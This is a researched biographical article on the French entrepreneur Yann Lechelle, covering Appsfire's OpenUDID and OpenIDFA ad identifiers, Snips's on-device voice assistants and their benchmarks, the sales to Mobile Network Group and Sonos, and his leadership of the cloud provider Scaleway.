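# The career of Yann Lechelle, from Appsfire and Snips to Scaleway and Probabl

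## Education, engineering jobs and Appsfire, to 2015

Yann Lechelle is a French software engineer and entrepreneur. He co-founded the app company Appsfire in 2009, became chief operating officer of the voice-assistant company Snips in 2015 and ran the cloud provider Scaleway from 2020 to the start of 2023. Appsfire and Snips were both sold to other companies. Later in 2023 he co-founded Probabl, which he heads. It employs many of the maintainers of scikit-learn, a popular open-source machine-learning library whose code anyone may read, use, change and redistribute under its licence. Lechelle has also campaigned for digital sovereignty, the ability of a country or region to run its essential computing without depending on foreign suppliers or law.

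Lechelle studied computer science at the American University of Paris, graduating with a bachelor's degree with highest honours, and later earned an MBA at INSEAD. Both degrees appear in a 2025 conference biography, pretalx's *Yann Lechelle*, and in INSEAD Knowledge's *Yann Lechelle*. His jobs in the 1990s are less well documented, and most of the information comes from his own career profile, which a recruitment site reproduces as Stackforce's *Yann Lechelle*.

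By that account, between 1987 and 1989, as a teenager, he co-wrote bulletin-board software for the Atari ST home computer that used a Minitel (the French state's subsidised home terminal) as the modem, and sold several hundred licences. After his degree he spent two years at Effix, which made software for banks' trading floors. He led the design of its graphical interface, taking his ideas from Interface Builder, a tool on NeXT computers that let programmers assemble a window from ready-made parts. In 1995 he moved to Cambridge Animation Systems in England, which made Animo, a program studios used to produce cartoons. Lechelle designed the first version of a system that connected Animo to the studios' archives of drawings, and the work took him to DreamWorks and Warner Bros. in Los Angeles.

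From December 1996 Lechelle worked in New York for SPNC, which sold market-data software and consulting to large banks. Reuters resold SPNC's products in Canada but competed with the firm in the United States. Lechelle was a partner by the time the telecoms group Global Crossing bought SPNC. He stayed five months to hand over the software and the team, then left for INSEAD in the summer of 2000.

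### Etheryl and its two teaching cases

Lechelle founded Etheryl in Paris in July 2001, straight after the MBA. It sold business schools a private online network for managing their students and graduates. This was called student relationship management, by analogy with customer relationship management software. In the Stackforce profile, Lechelle lists INSEAD, HEC Paris, Oxford and Manchester Business School among the clients, along with the staffing company Manpower and the engineering group Alstom.

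*Etheryl S.A.S (A)* (2006), an eleven-page INSEAD case for entrepreneurship students, describes the company as having a compelling service and a scalable business model but staying below its potential because of its founder's "lifestyle orientation". A lifestyle venture is a business that the owner keeps at a size that pays for a good life and leaves time to enjoy it. To grow faster, Lechelle would have needed outside money or partners, and either would have reduced his control. The case has students weigh that trade-off and presents several ways to finance and organise the growth.

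Lechelle, however, writes in the profile that INSEAD took an interest because he developed the business by selling more to each client as the relationship matured. The two accounts are compatible, but INSEAD's published summary is about growth that had not happened.

The sequel, INSEAD's *Etheryl (B)* (2014), begins in 2006, by which time Etheryl was a success. Two recent INSEAD graduates offered to buy it, and INSEAD calls the selling process "painful". Lechelle dates the sale to June 2007 and describes the buyers as private investors, so this was not a trade sale. He gives no price. He stepped down as chief executive but stayed another 18 months as chief technology officer, adapting the software for professional associations and companies.

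In October 2008, a few months after Apple opened its App Store, he co-founded KickYourApp, an agency that designed and programmed iPhone apps for brands. According to INSEAD, he worked 20 hours a day there. He withdrew to an advisory role in late 2009, and the design agency Change later bought the business. According to the second case, at Appsfire, unlike at KickYourApp, he regained the work-life balance he had enjoyed at Etheryl.

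### Appsfire and app discovery

Lechelle and the Israeli entrepreneur Ouriel Ohayon founded Appsfire in Paris in 2009 (some outlets give 2010) and opened a development office in Tel Aviv. Ohayon was chief executive, and Lechelle ran the technology and, by his own account, operations.

Their first product was a free app that recommended other apps. The app stores of the time held tens of thousands of programs but offered poor ways of finding them. Ohayon complained in StartupBeat's *Q&A with Appsfire co-founder and CEO Ouriel Ohayon* (2011) that browsing a store was impersonal and that the listings were too dense. Appsfire showed users what their friends had installed, what was popular in their country and which prices had dropped. By the spring of 2011 the company claimed 2 million downloads on iPhone and Android, and said that its users downloaded 3 million other apps a month, according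 to PocketGamer.biz's *Appsfire downloads hit 2 million as discovery tool secures $3.6 million*. Lechelle later put the figures for this phase at 12 million downloads and 2 million daily users.

The French investment firm Idinvest led Appsfire's 2011 funding round of $3.6 million, or about €2.5 million. Appsfire raised $4.1 million in all, according to *Mobile Network Group buys Appsfire* (2015), a report in the Israeli business daily Globes that also names the Lerer investment fund and Xavier Niel as investors. Niel, a French telecoms entrepreneur, is the main owner of Iliad, whose cloud subsidiary Lechelle would run five years after Appsfire's sale. The amount Niel invested is not public, but Appsfire raised only about $0.5 million outside the 2011 round.

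During these years Lechelle also helped found France Digitale, an association of French start-ups and their investors. In 2013 he co-founded SonetIn, which made private social networks for companies. Its competitor Jamespot later acquired it.

### OpenUDID

Lechelle's most widely used code from this period was for a device identifier rather than for recommending apps. A device identifier lets apps and advertisers recognise the same phone again. His handling of privacy in advertising is of some interest because Snips, his next employer, would make a selling point of keeping users' data on their own devices.

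Every iPhone at the time had a fixed code, the unique device identifier (UDID), that any app could read. Advertisers who paid by results relied on it for attribution, which means identifying the advertisement that led to an installation. If someone playing a game tapped an advertisement for a shopping app, the advertising network stored the phone's UDID with a record of the tap. When the shopping app first opened on a phone with the same UDID, the network charged the advertiser and credited the game. Developers also used the UDID to learn, for example, how long people played with a free version before they paid for the full one.

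Every company saw the same UDID for a given phone, and the owner could not change it. This made the UDID useful for attribution but bad for privacy, since any two companies could pool what they knew about one phone. Creighton (2012) writes in *A Brief Field Guide to Post-UDID Unique IDs on iOS*, a technical comparison for the security company Veracode, that researchers had spent more than a year catching popular apps that sent UDIDs to remote servers, sometimes unencrypted. Apple deprecated the UDID in iOS 5 in 2011, which meant that the function still worked but developers had notice to stop using it. In March 2012 Apple's reviewers began to reject apps that read it, which VentureBeat said caught the market off guard.

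Lechelle had started on a replacement on 28 August 2011 and finished version 1.0 on 9 September. The project's documentation, which survives in Ecosyste.ms' *OpenUDID*, sets five goals. The new identifier should be lasting and "sufficiently unique" for each device, and it should not derive from another sensitive number. Any app on the phone should be able to read the same value. The code should be open source, for both iPhone and Android, and users should be able to opt out from the beginning.

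Lechelle wrote on the company's blog that Appsfire was an advertising network as well as an app maker, and that it needed a substitute but was "not interested in a solution owned by any single provider". He was responding to rivals such as the games network OpenFeint, which had announced its own replacement a little earlier, as Andrew reported in *Appsfire calls one and all to adopt its open source OpenUDID*.

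The second goal was aimed at the popular shortcut of replacing the UDID with a phone's MAC address, a permanent number in its network hardware that users cannot reset. The developers' guide *How to Replace the UDID* (2011) recommended it as a full replacement. Some companies scrambled the address with a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length code that nobody can reverse. Creighton showed with a short calculation that hashing protects MAC addresses poorly. Apple then owned 147 address prefixes, each with room for 2^24 devices, which makes about 2.5 billion possible addresses. An attacker can hash all of them and look up the match.

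OpenUDID generated a 160-bit code. The first 128 bits came from hashing a string that contained the device's name, the process ID and the time; the other 32 were random. Sharing the code between apps was harder, because iOS isolates apps from one another. Lechelle used the pasteboard, the storage area behind copy and paste, which all apps could read and write. OpenUDID reserved 100 slots there. A newly installed app checked all of them, adopted the code that occurred most often and saved a copy in its own slot. It generated a new code only if every slot was empty or corrupted. Apple's documentation warned that deleting an app would also delete its pasteboard entries, so OpenUDID kept many copies to let the identifier outlive any single app.

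The first release also kept the old UDID on phones where an app was already installed, so that developers' records would stay continuous. This became a problem once Apple started rejecting apps that read the UDID, and on 25 March 2012 the project removed all code that did so.

Around the same time, most of the industry was choosing between competing device identifiers. Crashlytics, which made crash-reporting tools, released a competitor to OpenUDID called SecureUDID. One member of its team had worked on OpenUDID. Crashlytics objected that OpenUDID relied on a global identifier for the device and was "basically the same as the now-deprecated Apple UDID", as quoted by PocketGamer.biz. SecureUDID gave the same phone a different code for each group of apps that shared a secret key, so that two unrelated companies could not use the code to match their records of that phone.

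Ohayon replied for Appsfire that Crashlytics had played only a minor part in OpenUDID, and he doubted that SecureUDID was as new as its makers claimed. He argued that an advertising network must match a tap in one company's app with an installation of another company's app. Since a third party could not read SecureUDID's code, Appsfire called it "useless for advertising". Crashlytics disputed this, as Cult of Mac noted, and an advertising network could give all its customers the same key. But each app contained the key, and Creighton pointed out that anyone with a copy of the app could extract it. SecureUDID was therefore less private than its name suggested. Crashlytics was nonetheless right about OpenUDID, which, like the UDID, identified a phone by a code that stayed the same for years and that any app could read.

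The opt-out caused a smaller dispute. After a marketing company published a chart showing that OpenUDID had no opt-out, Ohayon replied in PocketGamer.biz's *Opt-out is hard coded into OpenUDID, clarifies Appsfire's Ouriel Ohayon* that it was "hard coded", and Lechelle added that SecureUDID had adopted exactly the same mechanism. The chart was wrong, but so was Lechelle's claim, at least for the versions that Creighton examined in April 2012. OpenUDID recorded a refusal in one app's slot and other apps ignored it, so users had to opt out of each app separately. SecureUDID checked all the slots, so one refusal covered every app that used the system.

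Advertisers adopted it anyway. A PocketGamer.biz headline of April 2012 counted 16 companies, and Lechelle later spoke of about 17 advertising networks.

Apple then introduced its own replacements with iOS 6 in September 2012. One identifier was shared by all of a company's apps, and another, the advertising identifier or IDFA, could be read by every app. A setting let users limit advertising based on the IDFA. *UDID Replacement APIs in iOS 6* observed that Apple could not verify what companies did with the IDFA on their own servers. Still, the industry now had an official tool for attribution. According to NSHipster's *NSUUID /CFUUIDRef /UIDevice -uniqueIdentifier /-identifierForVendor*, Apple began enforcing the UDID ban for all apps on 1 May 2013. On 7 June, Lechelle called on developers to abandon OpenUDID in a blog post whose title ended with a salute to Apple's advertising identifier.

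### The turn to advertising, and OpenIDFA

Apple was also making app recommendation harder. In April 2013 it removed AppGratis, another Paris-based discovery service, from the App Store for allegedly breaking the rules on promoting other companies' apps. Appsfire also depended on Apple allowing such services in its store. In December 2013 Appsfire gave up discovery and became an advertising network for other companies' apps. Ohayon later described the change as "a big bet", while PocketGamer.biz's *Appsfire acquired by Mobile Network Group for a rumoured $30 million* (2015) linked it to Apple's ban on promotion services. The timing supports the link to Apple's ban, though the change could also have been a bet.

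The new business replaced the usual banners with "native" advertisements, which match the look of the surrounding app. Advertisers paid for installations, and app publishers earned money from the space. Lechelle claims 3,000 publishers and 150 million end users on his profile, while Ohayon spoke of "hundreds of apps" when the company was sold. The founders' figures are hard to reconcile, though they may have counted different things, such as publishers who signed up and apps that showed advertisements regularly.

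Advertising networks need attribution, which Apple disrupted again within weeks of the change. At the start of February 2014, its reviewers rejected several apps that collected the IDFA without showing any advertisements. This affected a common practice in which a shop's app might record what a customer had looked at so that advertisements elsewhere could bring the customer back. In *OpenIDFA*, Lechelle, writing as ylechelle, says he began work on his response on 4 February 2014 and first released it on 7 February.

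OpenIDFA differed from OpenUDID at the root, because its codes expired. Lechelle called it "the Snapchat of device IDs", after the app whose messages disappear. It stored nothing in a shared place. Each app computed a code, or token, from characteristics of the phone and hashed it in such a way that the result held for one day only. In outline:

token = hash(characteristics of the phone, date)

Two apps on the same phone generate the same token on a given day without communicating, and the token changes the next day.

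A single token can link a tap to an installation only if both happen on the same day. Lechelle expected that to cover well over three quarters of cases. For the rest, he offered a batch of three tokens, covering the day of the tap and the next two days. If a user taps an advertisement inside a game on Monday, the game computes the tokens for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday and sends them to the advertising network's server with a record of the tap. On Wednesday the user opens the newly installed shopping app, which sends its own token for that day. The server matches this to the game's third token and credits the game. If the user waits until Thursday instead, the shopping app's token matches nothing and the link is permanently lost. In *OpenIDFA Creator*, Lechelle told the advertising trade publication AdExchanger that restarting the phone could also break the link.

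The design did not quite rule out tracking beyond three days, although Lechelle held that it did. If the game requests a batch on Monday and another on Tuesday, the first covers Monday to Wednesday and the second Tuesday to Thursday, so they share two tokens. A company that kept both batches could tell that they came from the same phone, and with a new batch every day or two it could track that phone for as long as the user kept playing. The limit therefore depended on companies deleting old tokens, which Lechelle encouraged them to do daily. OpenIDFA also gave users no way to switch it off. It relied on automatic expiry instead of a switch like the IDFA's, which Lechelle thought few people knew about.

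Lechelle did not publish OpenIDFA's source code at first, a reversal of his approach with OpenUDID. He told AdExchanger that several companies had turned OpenUDID into their own variants, which "just creates more noise", and that this time he wanted "a centralized process". An early copy of the documentation, in CocoaPods' *OpenIDFA 0.0.1* (2014), gives a second reason, which is that closed code helped protect the features that limited tracking, since a company with the source could remove the expiry. The second reason is better, because the first comes close to the single ownership that Lechelle had argued against in 2011, even though he gave the library away.

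Selected reviewers received the OpenIDFA source code on 12 February, and everybody else received it about five weeks later, on 18 March. Lechelle then described OpenIDFA as open source, but its Creative Commons licence forbade distributing modified versions, which the usual definition of open source requires a licence to allow.

### The sale to Mobile Network Group

Mobile Network Group, a French mobile-marketing company, bought Appsfire in February 2015. The buyer was founded in 2003 and had about fifty employees when it listed on Alternext, the Paris market for smaller companies, in March 2012, according to Euronext's *Introduction de Mobile Network Group sur NYSE Alternext* (2012). FinSMEs' *Mobile Network Group Acquires Appsfire* (2015) describes the two companies as complementary, since Appsfire had clients in 45 countries and an American business, which Mobile Network Group lacked.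 Ohayon said that Appsfire would gain access to the larger company's customers.

The price Mobile Network Group paid for Appsfire is uncertain. Globes put it at $30 million but said Appsfire had not officially disclosed the amount. PocketGamer.biz reported the same figure as a rumour, and neither named a source. FinSMEs and The Next Web, in *French ad tech company Appsfire has been acquired by Mobile Network Group* (2015), reported only that the amount was undisclosed. If the $30 million figure is right, the buyer paid about seven times what investors had put in.

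The buyer's accounts give some reason to doubt the reported price of $30 million, roughly €26 million at the time. The Journal officiel's *Avis de réunion*, a shareholder notice of May 2016, after the purchase, gives Mobile Network Group's share capital as €923,991 and its share premium, the amount shareholders had paid above the face value of their shares, as €9.76 million. Together they come to €10.7 million. If the company had paid the full price in new shares, the two items would normally have risen by about €26 million. The parent company also lost €1.5 million in 2015. In the same notice, the board asked for permission to buy back up to a tenth of the shares for at most €4.17 million. That would value the whole group at about €42 million, and companies tend to set such ceilings above the market price.

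The price could still have been $30 million. The group could have borrowed, tied part of the payment to later results, or written earlier losses off against the premium. But that would have been a very large purchase for a company of its size, so the figure is safer to treat as an upper estimate than as the price.

INSEAD Knowledge credits Lechelle with having "founded, grown and exited" five start-ups. His own profile lists four that he founded or co-founded and that were sold: Etheryl, KickYourApp, SonetIn and Appsfire. The fifth is presumably SPNC or Snips, both of which he joined after others had started them. He began work at Snips in May 2015.

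## Chief operating officer of Snips, 2015 to 2019

Rand Hindi, Michael Fester and Maël Primet founded Snips, a Paris artificial-intelligence company, in 2013, according to *Sonos Acquires Snips for $37.5 Million* (2019), an article on the news site Voicebot. Lechelle joined as chief operating officer two years later. His 2025 biography on pretalx lists Snips among the companies he "founded and developed", but a Techsylvania conference biography from his time at Snips gives his title as COO, and a later one for the Kinnernet conference says he grew the company "as COO".

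Snips became known for voice assistants that processed data on the user's own device, without sending it to a remote server.

### Money, staff and customers

In his Stackforce profile, Lechelle writes that he raised and managed more than €25 million at Snips and increased its staff from 8 to 80. Eniac Ventures led a $6 million round in 2015, and Korelya Capital and MAIF Avenir led a $13.45 million round in June 2017. Including a smaller round in between, investors put in about $21 million. Lechelle's total also includes subsidies, loans and research tax credits, which would account for the difference.

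The staff figure of 80 is harder to check. CE Pro's *Sonos Acquires AI Voice Platform Snips for $37.5M* (2019) gives "over 50" engineers, machine-learning specialists and product developers at the time of the sale. The rest may have worked in sales and administration, or Snips may have shrunk by then.

Lechelle says he moved Snips from its original plans for consumer products towards selling to businesses, built the sales team, and ran operations in the United States and Japan. From the summer of 2017, developers could build a voice assistant for their own device on a Snips website called the console. Hobbyists used it for free, so the income had to come from companies, which could also hire Snips to build the assistant for them. By May 2018, more than 13,000 developers had created over 23,000 assistants. Snips named the chip maker NXP, the bank BNP Paribas, the electrical-equipment maker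 Legrand and the logistics company Nippon Express as partners or customers.

In a reply on Product Hunt's *Snips Voice Platform* page, apparently written by Primet, Snips said it wanted to free other businesses from relying on Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. The company said it would also try to accept commands written for Amazon's Alexa so that device makers could switch easily.

In May 2018, however, Snips announced a consumer product, a smart speaker called Snips AIR, for release in 2019. It planned to pay for the speaker with an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens. Owners would be able to spend these AIR tokens on voice apps from independent developers. *Snips to Enter Smart Speaker Arena and Fund the Effort with an ICO* (2018) explains the attraction by noting that SoundHound, a rival, had just raised $100 million and that Amazon reportedly had 5,000 people working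 on Alexa. Snips never completed the token sale. Lechelle's account of a move from consumers to businesses leaves out this attempt to return to consumer products three years after he arrived.

Outside the company, Lechelle helped found Hub France IA, a French artificial intelligence association. A speaker biography from Minds calls him a co-founder, while Kinnernet calls him a "founding member". By 2025 he was on its board and its vice-president for the ecosystem.

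### How Snips processed a command

*Snips Voice Platform* (Coucke, Saade and colleagues, 2018) describes the company's technology. Snips employees wrote the paper, but Lechelle was not a co-author. The reference hardware was the Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer with a 1.4 GHz processor and 1 GB of memory. A user might say "Hey Snips, turn on the kitchen lights" to such a device.

In the first stage, a small neural network continuously checks the microphone signal for the wake word, "Hey Snips". The platform paper leaves this stage out, but Coucke, Chlieh and colleagues (2018) described it in *Efficient keyword spotting using dilated convolutions and gating* and released recordings of more than 2,200 speakers saying the phrase. After detecting the wake word, Snips kept the audio on the device and passed it to the next stage, whereas a typical cloud assistant starts streaming it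 to a server.

That stage turns speech into text, using two models. The acoustic model takes a 25-millisecond slice of sound every 10 milliseconds and estimates which speech sounds it is likely to contain. For the start of "kitchen" it might give a high probability to "k" and a lower one to "t". The language model supplies the probability of each possible sentence, whatever the sound. The software then looks for the sentence with the highest value of

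P(sound | sentence) × P(sentence)

where the first factor is the probability of hearing this sound if someone speaks that sentence.

Snips calculated the second factor from each assistant's example commands. It replaced each room name in the examples with the placeholder ROOM, measured how often short sequences of words occurred, and allowed any room on a list to fill the placeholder. "Turn on the kitchen lights" therefore scored well even if the examples contained only "turn on the bedroom lights". The lighting assistant needed a vocabulary of only about 400 words, so it had few words that sounded like "kitchen".

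With a small vocabulary, the software tends to replace an unknown word with the nearest one it has. Snips therefore calculated a probability for each recognised word and marked the word as unknown if the probability was too low. If a speaker adds "sweetheart" to the end of a command, the software can drop that word and process the rest.

The last stage extracts the intent, meaning what the user wants done, and the slots, meaning the details. It first compares the text with patterns built from the example commands, such as "turn on the (kitchen, hall or bedroom) lights". If one matches, the result is immediate:

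- intent: SwitchLightOn
- room: kitchen

If no pattern matches, as with "could we have some light in the kitchen", a statistical classifier picks the most likely intent and a second model labels the words that fill its slots. This stage took about 60 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi. The device maker's code then switches on the lamp.

### Accuracy against cloud services

The platform paper compares Snips with cloud services only on the last stage, using written sentences. It uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. On an existing benchmark by other researchers, Snips scored 0.877, Microsoft's service 0.916, IBM's 0.752 and Google's 0.687. However, Snips tested its own system in January 2018, while the cloud scores dated from August 2017.

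For a second comparison, Snips collected more than 16,000 sentences covering seven intents, such as booking a restaurant or playing music. It trained each service on the same examples and measured how well each filled the slots. With 70 training sentences, Snips scored 0.790 and the best competitor, Facebook's Wit.ai, scored 0.725. With 2,000, Snips scored 0.930 and Microsoft 0.932. The advantage with little data was useful commercially because the maker of a new coffee machine has few examples at first.

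Coucke and colleagues also tested the full system on speech, but did not compare it with a cloud competitor. They divided 1,776 lighting commands, recorded by volunteers or paid contributors, into fifths and tested the system on each fifth after training it on the other four. For SwitchLightOn, the F1 score for recognising the intent was 0.86, compared with 0.92 when the last stage received a perfect transcript. For the room name, the scores were 0.94 and 0.97. The training data always included every room name, so the test measured how well the system handled new phrasings but not new rooms.

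Five months later, Saade, Coucke and colleagues (2018) added the missing comparison in *Spoken Language Understanding on the Edge*. They counted a command as correct only if the system got both the intent and every slot right. To simulate a user across the room, they replayed the recordings through a loudspeaker two metres from the microphones.

| Task | Distance | Snips, correct | Google, correct |
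|---|---|---|---|
| Lights, English | Close | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Lights, English | 2 metres | 71.7% | 73.4% |
| Music, English | Close | 68.7% | 47.8% |
| Music, English | 2 metres | 39.0% | 38.3% |
| Music, French | Close | 75.1% | 42.3% |
| Music, French | 2 metres | 55.0% | 21.9% |

For lighting commands, the results support Snips's claim to match a cloud service, though both systems failed more than a quarter of the time at two metres, a normal distance for a smart speaker. The music test was a less even comparison because Snips had trained its system on a catalogue of artists, while Google's speech recognition was general-purpose. Google's accuracy fell sharply for less popular names, but it led by 58.8% to 42.1% for the 1,000 most-streamed artists in English at two metres. The test therefore shows how much a specialised vocabulary helps with obscure names, but not that Snips had better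 speech recognition overall.

### The cost of private by design

Snips called its system "private by design", meaning that it sent no user data to any remote location. At Appsfire, Lechelle had tried to limit tracking by making advertising identifiers expire. Snips went further and collected nothing from users, so unlike cloud providers, it could not improve its software with customers' recordings and had to find its training data elsewhere.

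Snips trained its acoustic model on hundreds to thousands of hours of transcribed speech from public and commercial sources, most of it clear and recorded close to a microphone. To imitate homes, Snips generated thousands of virtual rooms, placed a speaker and a microphone at random in each, and calculated how the recordings would sound there with echo and noise.

Snips paid people on crowdsourcing sites to write example commands. A contributor might receive the intent "switch the lights on" and the room "bedroom", and write "I want lights in the bedroom right now!" At least two out of three other contributors had to approve each sentence. Snips then trained models on part of the collection and used them to find labelling errors in the rest, for instance where someone had written "guest bedroom" but the label covered only "bedroom". In Snips's own test, going from 10 to 500 sentences per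 intent raised the F1 score for slots, such as the room, by 0.32 on average. But the contributors wrote what they imagined users would say, and without recordings Snips had no direct way to find out what customers really said.

Snips was also working on federated learning, in which each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. In *Federated Learning for Keyword Spotting*, Leroy, Coucke and colleagues (2018) estimated that training the wake-word detector this way would require each user to upload about 8 MB. They tested the method on crowdsourced recordings to simulate real users.

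The other drawback was that each assistant covered only one subject. Snips restricted them to make up for the limits of its acoustic model, which it had chosen to fit the Raspberry Pi. The 10 MB model was mediocre at general transcription, getting 7.6% of words wrong on clear audiobook readings, against 4.8% for a standard research system. The vocabulary for a single subject could still be large. The English music assistant had more than 65,000 words and took up 80 MB. Users could also add their own contacts or favourite artists, which the device built into its models without uploading them. This took seconds or, for larger assistants, a few dozen seconds.

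Coucke and colleagues argue that the restriction does not make an assistant less usable, because it only has to recognise requests that the device can carry out. This is convincing for a lamp or a coffee machine, but less so for a general smart speaker, whose owner expects to ask about anything. The planned Snips AIR would have competed with Alexa in handling that range of requests. The technology was better suited to the manufacturers that Lechelle's sales team was pursuing.

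### The sale to Sonos

Sonos, an American maker of wireless speakers, bought all of Snips on 14 November 2019. Sonos's *Form 8-K* (2019), a filing with the US securities regulator, gives the price as about $37.5 million, subject to adjustments and to holdbacks, sums a buyer keeps back for a time in case of later claims. That was about 1.8 times what investors had put in but less than their $50 million valuation of the company in 2017, according to the data provider PitchBook. The regulator exempted Sonos from publishing Snips's accounts, so the filing doesn't include the company's sales. Lechelle left the same month.

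Sonos's chief executive, Patrick Spence, told shareholders that Snips would bring expertise and intellectual property, including patents. He cited research that music was the most popular use of voice assistants. Sonos wanted voice control for music and for its own speakers, rather than an "ask anything" service like those of the large technology companies, so the narrow range of Snips's assistants was hardly a drawback.

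Within the month, Snips announced that it would close the console to outside developers, who would then be unable to change the assistants they had built. Snips had open-sourced the code for its language-understanding stage, but that code covered only the step from text to intent.

*Sonos shutting down local voice option Snips* (2019), a post by the open-source home-automation project Home Assistant, called the closure "a very bad move". It pointed out that Snips had first announced the end of "public access to" the console and then deleted those words, which suggested that the console itself would keep running. The project thought Sonos could have kept supporting Snips users, some of whom would now turn to cloud services. The criticism was fair, because Snips had offered developers independence from the large platforms but made them depend on its own servers to build and update their assistants.

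### From Sonos Voice Control to 27voice

The former Snips team stayed in Paris and spent two and a half years on Sonos Voice Control, which came out in the United States on 1 June 2022. It responds to "Hey Sonos" and controls music and speakers. *On-device voice control on Sonos speakers* (Coucke, Dureau and colleagues, 2022) describes much the same design as at Snips. All speech processing happens on the speaker, the vocabulary is limited to music, and the system is trained on scripted recordings and simulated rooms. Volunteers from Sonos's testing programme supplied further data.

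Because the audio stays on the speaker, an accidental activation does not send a private conversation to a server. The software can also keep processing speech after a command, so a user can say "louder" without repeating the wake word. The team made it run on every voice-capable model Sonos had sold, which supports Lechelle's statement that Snips's technology reached existing speakers. According to ABI Research's *Sonos Bets on Loosening Amazon and Google’s Smart Home Voice Control Grip*, the service launched only in English, with French due later that year, and could not start music on Spotify.

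Sonos still offers it, though in September 2026 users replying to Sonos Community's *Google Assistant is now Gemini* complained that it lacked Swedish and Dutch. On 6 November 2026, the date reported in *Sonos' new voice assistant is launching in early access on November 6* (Campbell, 2026), Sonos opened a successor, Sonos 27voice, to a limited number of American customers. The new assistant can find an album from a description of its cover and answer general-knowledge questions, the kind of service that Spence had ruled out in 2019. According to Sonos's instructions, it does not work without an internet connection. Sonos presents 27voice as an upgrade, although customers can switch back to the older assistant. They cannot run both on the same system.

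## Chief executive of Scaleway, 2020 to 2023

Lechelle became chief executive of the French cloud provider Scaleway on 2 March 2020, four months after he left Snips. Xavier Niel had started the business in 1999 as Online, which sold web hosting and domain names. A sister company began renting out whole servers under the name Dedibox in 2006 and merged with Online in 2010. Online launched a cloud service called Scaleway in 2015 and later took that name for the whole company.

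Scaleway belongs to Iliad, the telecoms group that runs the French internet and mobile operator Free. Niel, an earlier investor in Appsfire, founded Iliad, and his family owns almost 99% of it through a holding company. According to Scaleway's announcement, reproduced in Bell (2020), the outgoing chief executive, Arnaud de Bermingham, chose Lechelle. De Bermingham, whom Scaleway regards as its founder, stayed on as president. Scaleway had 250 employees at the time. Stackforce's summary of Lechelle's career wrongly calls Lechelle a co-founder of Scaleway.

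### What a cloud provider sells

A cloud provider rents out computing over the internet, so customers pay for what they use instead of buying machines. The most basic product is infrastructure, meaning servers, storage and network connections on which customers install their own software. A platform service adds the operating system and the tools for running programs, so developers supply only their code. Some companies also sell finished applications, such as email. Scaleway concentrated on infrastructure and platforms.

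Scaleway's main competitors were the American hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Together they controlled 70% of the European market, according to *La guerre du cloud doit avoir lieu !* (Annales des Mines, 2023), a summary of a study by two students of the Corps des mines, a French state engineering corps. Scaleway had 0.8% of the European market for infrastructure services in 2020, and its French rival OVHcloud had 4%.

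Customers find it hard to leave a hyperscaler. The students found that American providers gave start-ups free credits worth $100,000 on average. A start-up that spends them on a provider's proprietary database writes its software to suit that database and has to rewrite it to leave. It must also pay an egress fee to take its data out. Bringing data in was free, but in June 2022 the hyperscalers charged about $0.05 per gigabyte to move it out. For 100 terabytes that comes to $5,000, nearly as much as renting four mid-sized servers for a year at the hyperscalers' average price. The students call such fees prohibitive, but for many companies the rewriting is probably the bigger obstacle. The fees matter more to a customer that splits its work between two clouds, because it pays every time data leaves one for the other.

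European buyers also worry about American law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities, with a warrant or similar order, demand data that an American provider controls, even if the data is stored in Europe. EUISS (2025), the EU's institute for security studies, lists the confidentiality of European data among the risks of American dominance. Scaleway owned its data centres in the Paris region, wrote much of its own software, and made this independence a selling point.

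### Products, prices and remote work

By the end of 2021 Scaleway had 40 products. Lechelle wrote in Scaleway's *Full steam ahead towards a true multi-cloud offering* that these met about 80% of the market's needs. He planned for Scaleway to sell basic services that were easy to combine with other companies' clouds, rather than match every service of the hyperscalers. The students' study gives some support to this approach, since it attributes 85% of the hyperscalers' revenue to computing power, databases and two kinds of storage.

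Scaleway's main product for combining clouds was Kosmos, which let a single Kubernetes installation manage servers from several providers. Kubernetes is an open-source program that assigns each part of an application to a server and restarts the parts that fail. With Kosmos, a retailer could run its website on both Amazon and Scaleway, then shift more of it to Scaleway by changing the configuration. But Kosmos could not convert a proprietary database or remove a competitor's fees for transferring data out, so it helped most with software that was already portable.

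Scaleway's rental of Apple computers shows how its hourly pricing worked. Developers need a Mac to build iPhone apps, and in early 2021 Scaleway began renting out the Mac mini with Apple's new M1 processor for €0.10 an hour, according to Product Hunt. Apple's licence required rentals of at least 24 hours, so the minimum bill was €2.40. A company that needed the machine for two days before each monthly release would pay €4.80 a month. Renting it for 30 days cost €72, so about eleven months of continuous rental cost as much as buying the cheapest model in France, which Apple sold for €799. Renting suited occasional users, or companies that did not want to maintain the hardware.

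Scaleway also brought its older business of renting out whole physical servers into the cloud range, under the name Elastic Metal. The cheapest server cost €0.083 an hour or €29.99 a month, so the monthly rate was cheaper after about 15 days. Lechelle promoted Elastic Metal by saying customers needed "choice, resilience, price transparency".

The students found that Scaleway and OVHcloud charged about $0.10 an hour for an ordinary virtual server with four processors and 16 GB of memory, while the hyperscalers charged about $0.15. Scaleway then raised the prices of most of its products on 1 December 2022, according to a notice listed in its *Big, Efficient & Open*.

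Most of this happened during the pandemic. Lechelle writes in his profile that he introduced "full-remote policies" and that staff satisfaction stayed high, with a score above 4.6 on the employer-review site Glassdoor.

### Growth at Scaleway and in the market

Lechelle also says in his profile that he tripled the staff to more than 600, and he repeats the claim in a 2026 conference biography for PyCon DE. Scaleway had 250 employees according to the announcement of his appointment, so growth to 600 would be 2.4 times. Scaleway had about 400 employees in November 2021, so it would have had to grow by half in little more than a year to reach 600 before he left.

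He writes that annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of customers' continuing payments, rose by 50% to nine digits in euros, or at least €100 million. Craft's *Scaleway*, a business directory entry, gives revenue of €103.2 million for 2022, which is consistent with his figure, although revenue over a year and recurring revenue at one date are different measures. Iliad's *Document d'enregistrement universel 2023* is of little help because it divides the group into France, Italy and Poland, and Scaleway is one of several French brands. Scaleway would have contributed only about 1% of the group's €9.24 billion revenue in 2023.

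A rise of 50% over almost three years is about 15% a year. Lechelle wrote in 2021 that public cloud markets were growing by as much as 30% to 40% a year, and he says that Scaleway's public cloud sales beat the market three years in a row. That claim can be consistent with the 50% rise if the older hosting business grew slowly or shrank, but the company as a whole would still have grown more slowly than the public cloud market. Staff numbers also rose faster than sales, so on these figures recurring revenue per employee fell by more than a third.

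Other European providers were losing ground too. Lechelle cited figures from the market-research firm Synergy Research that showed their share of the European market falling from 27% in 2017 to under 16% in 2021.

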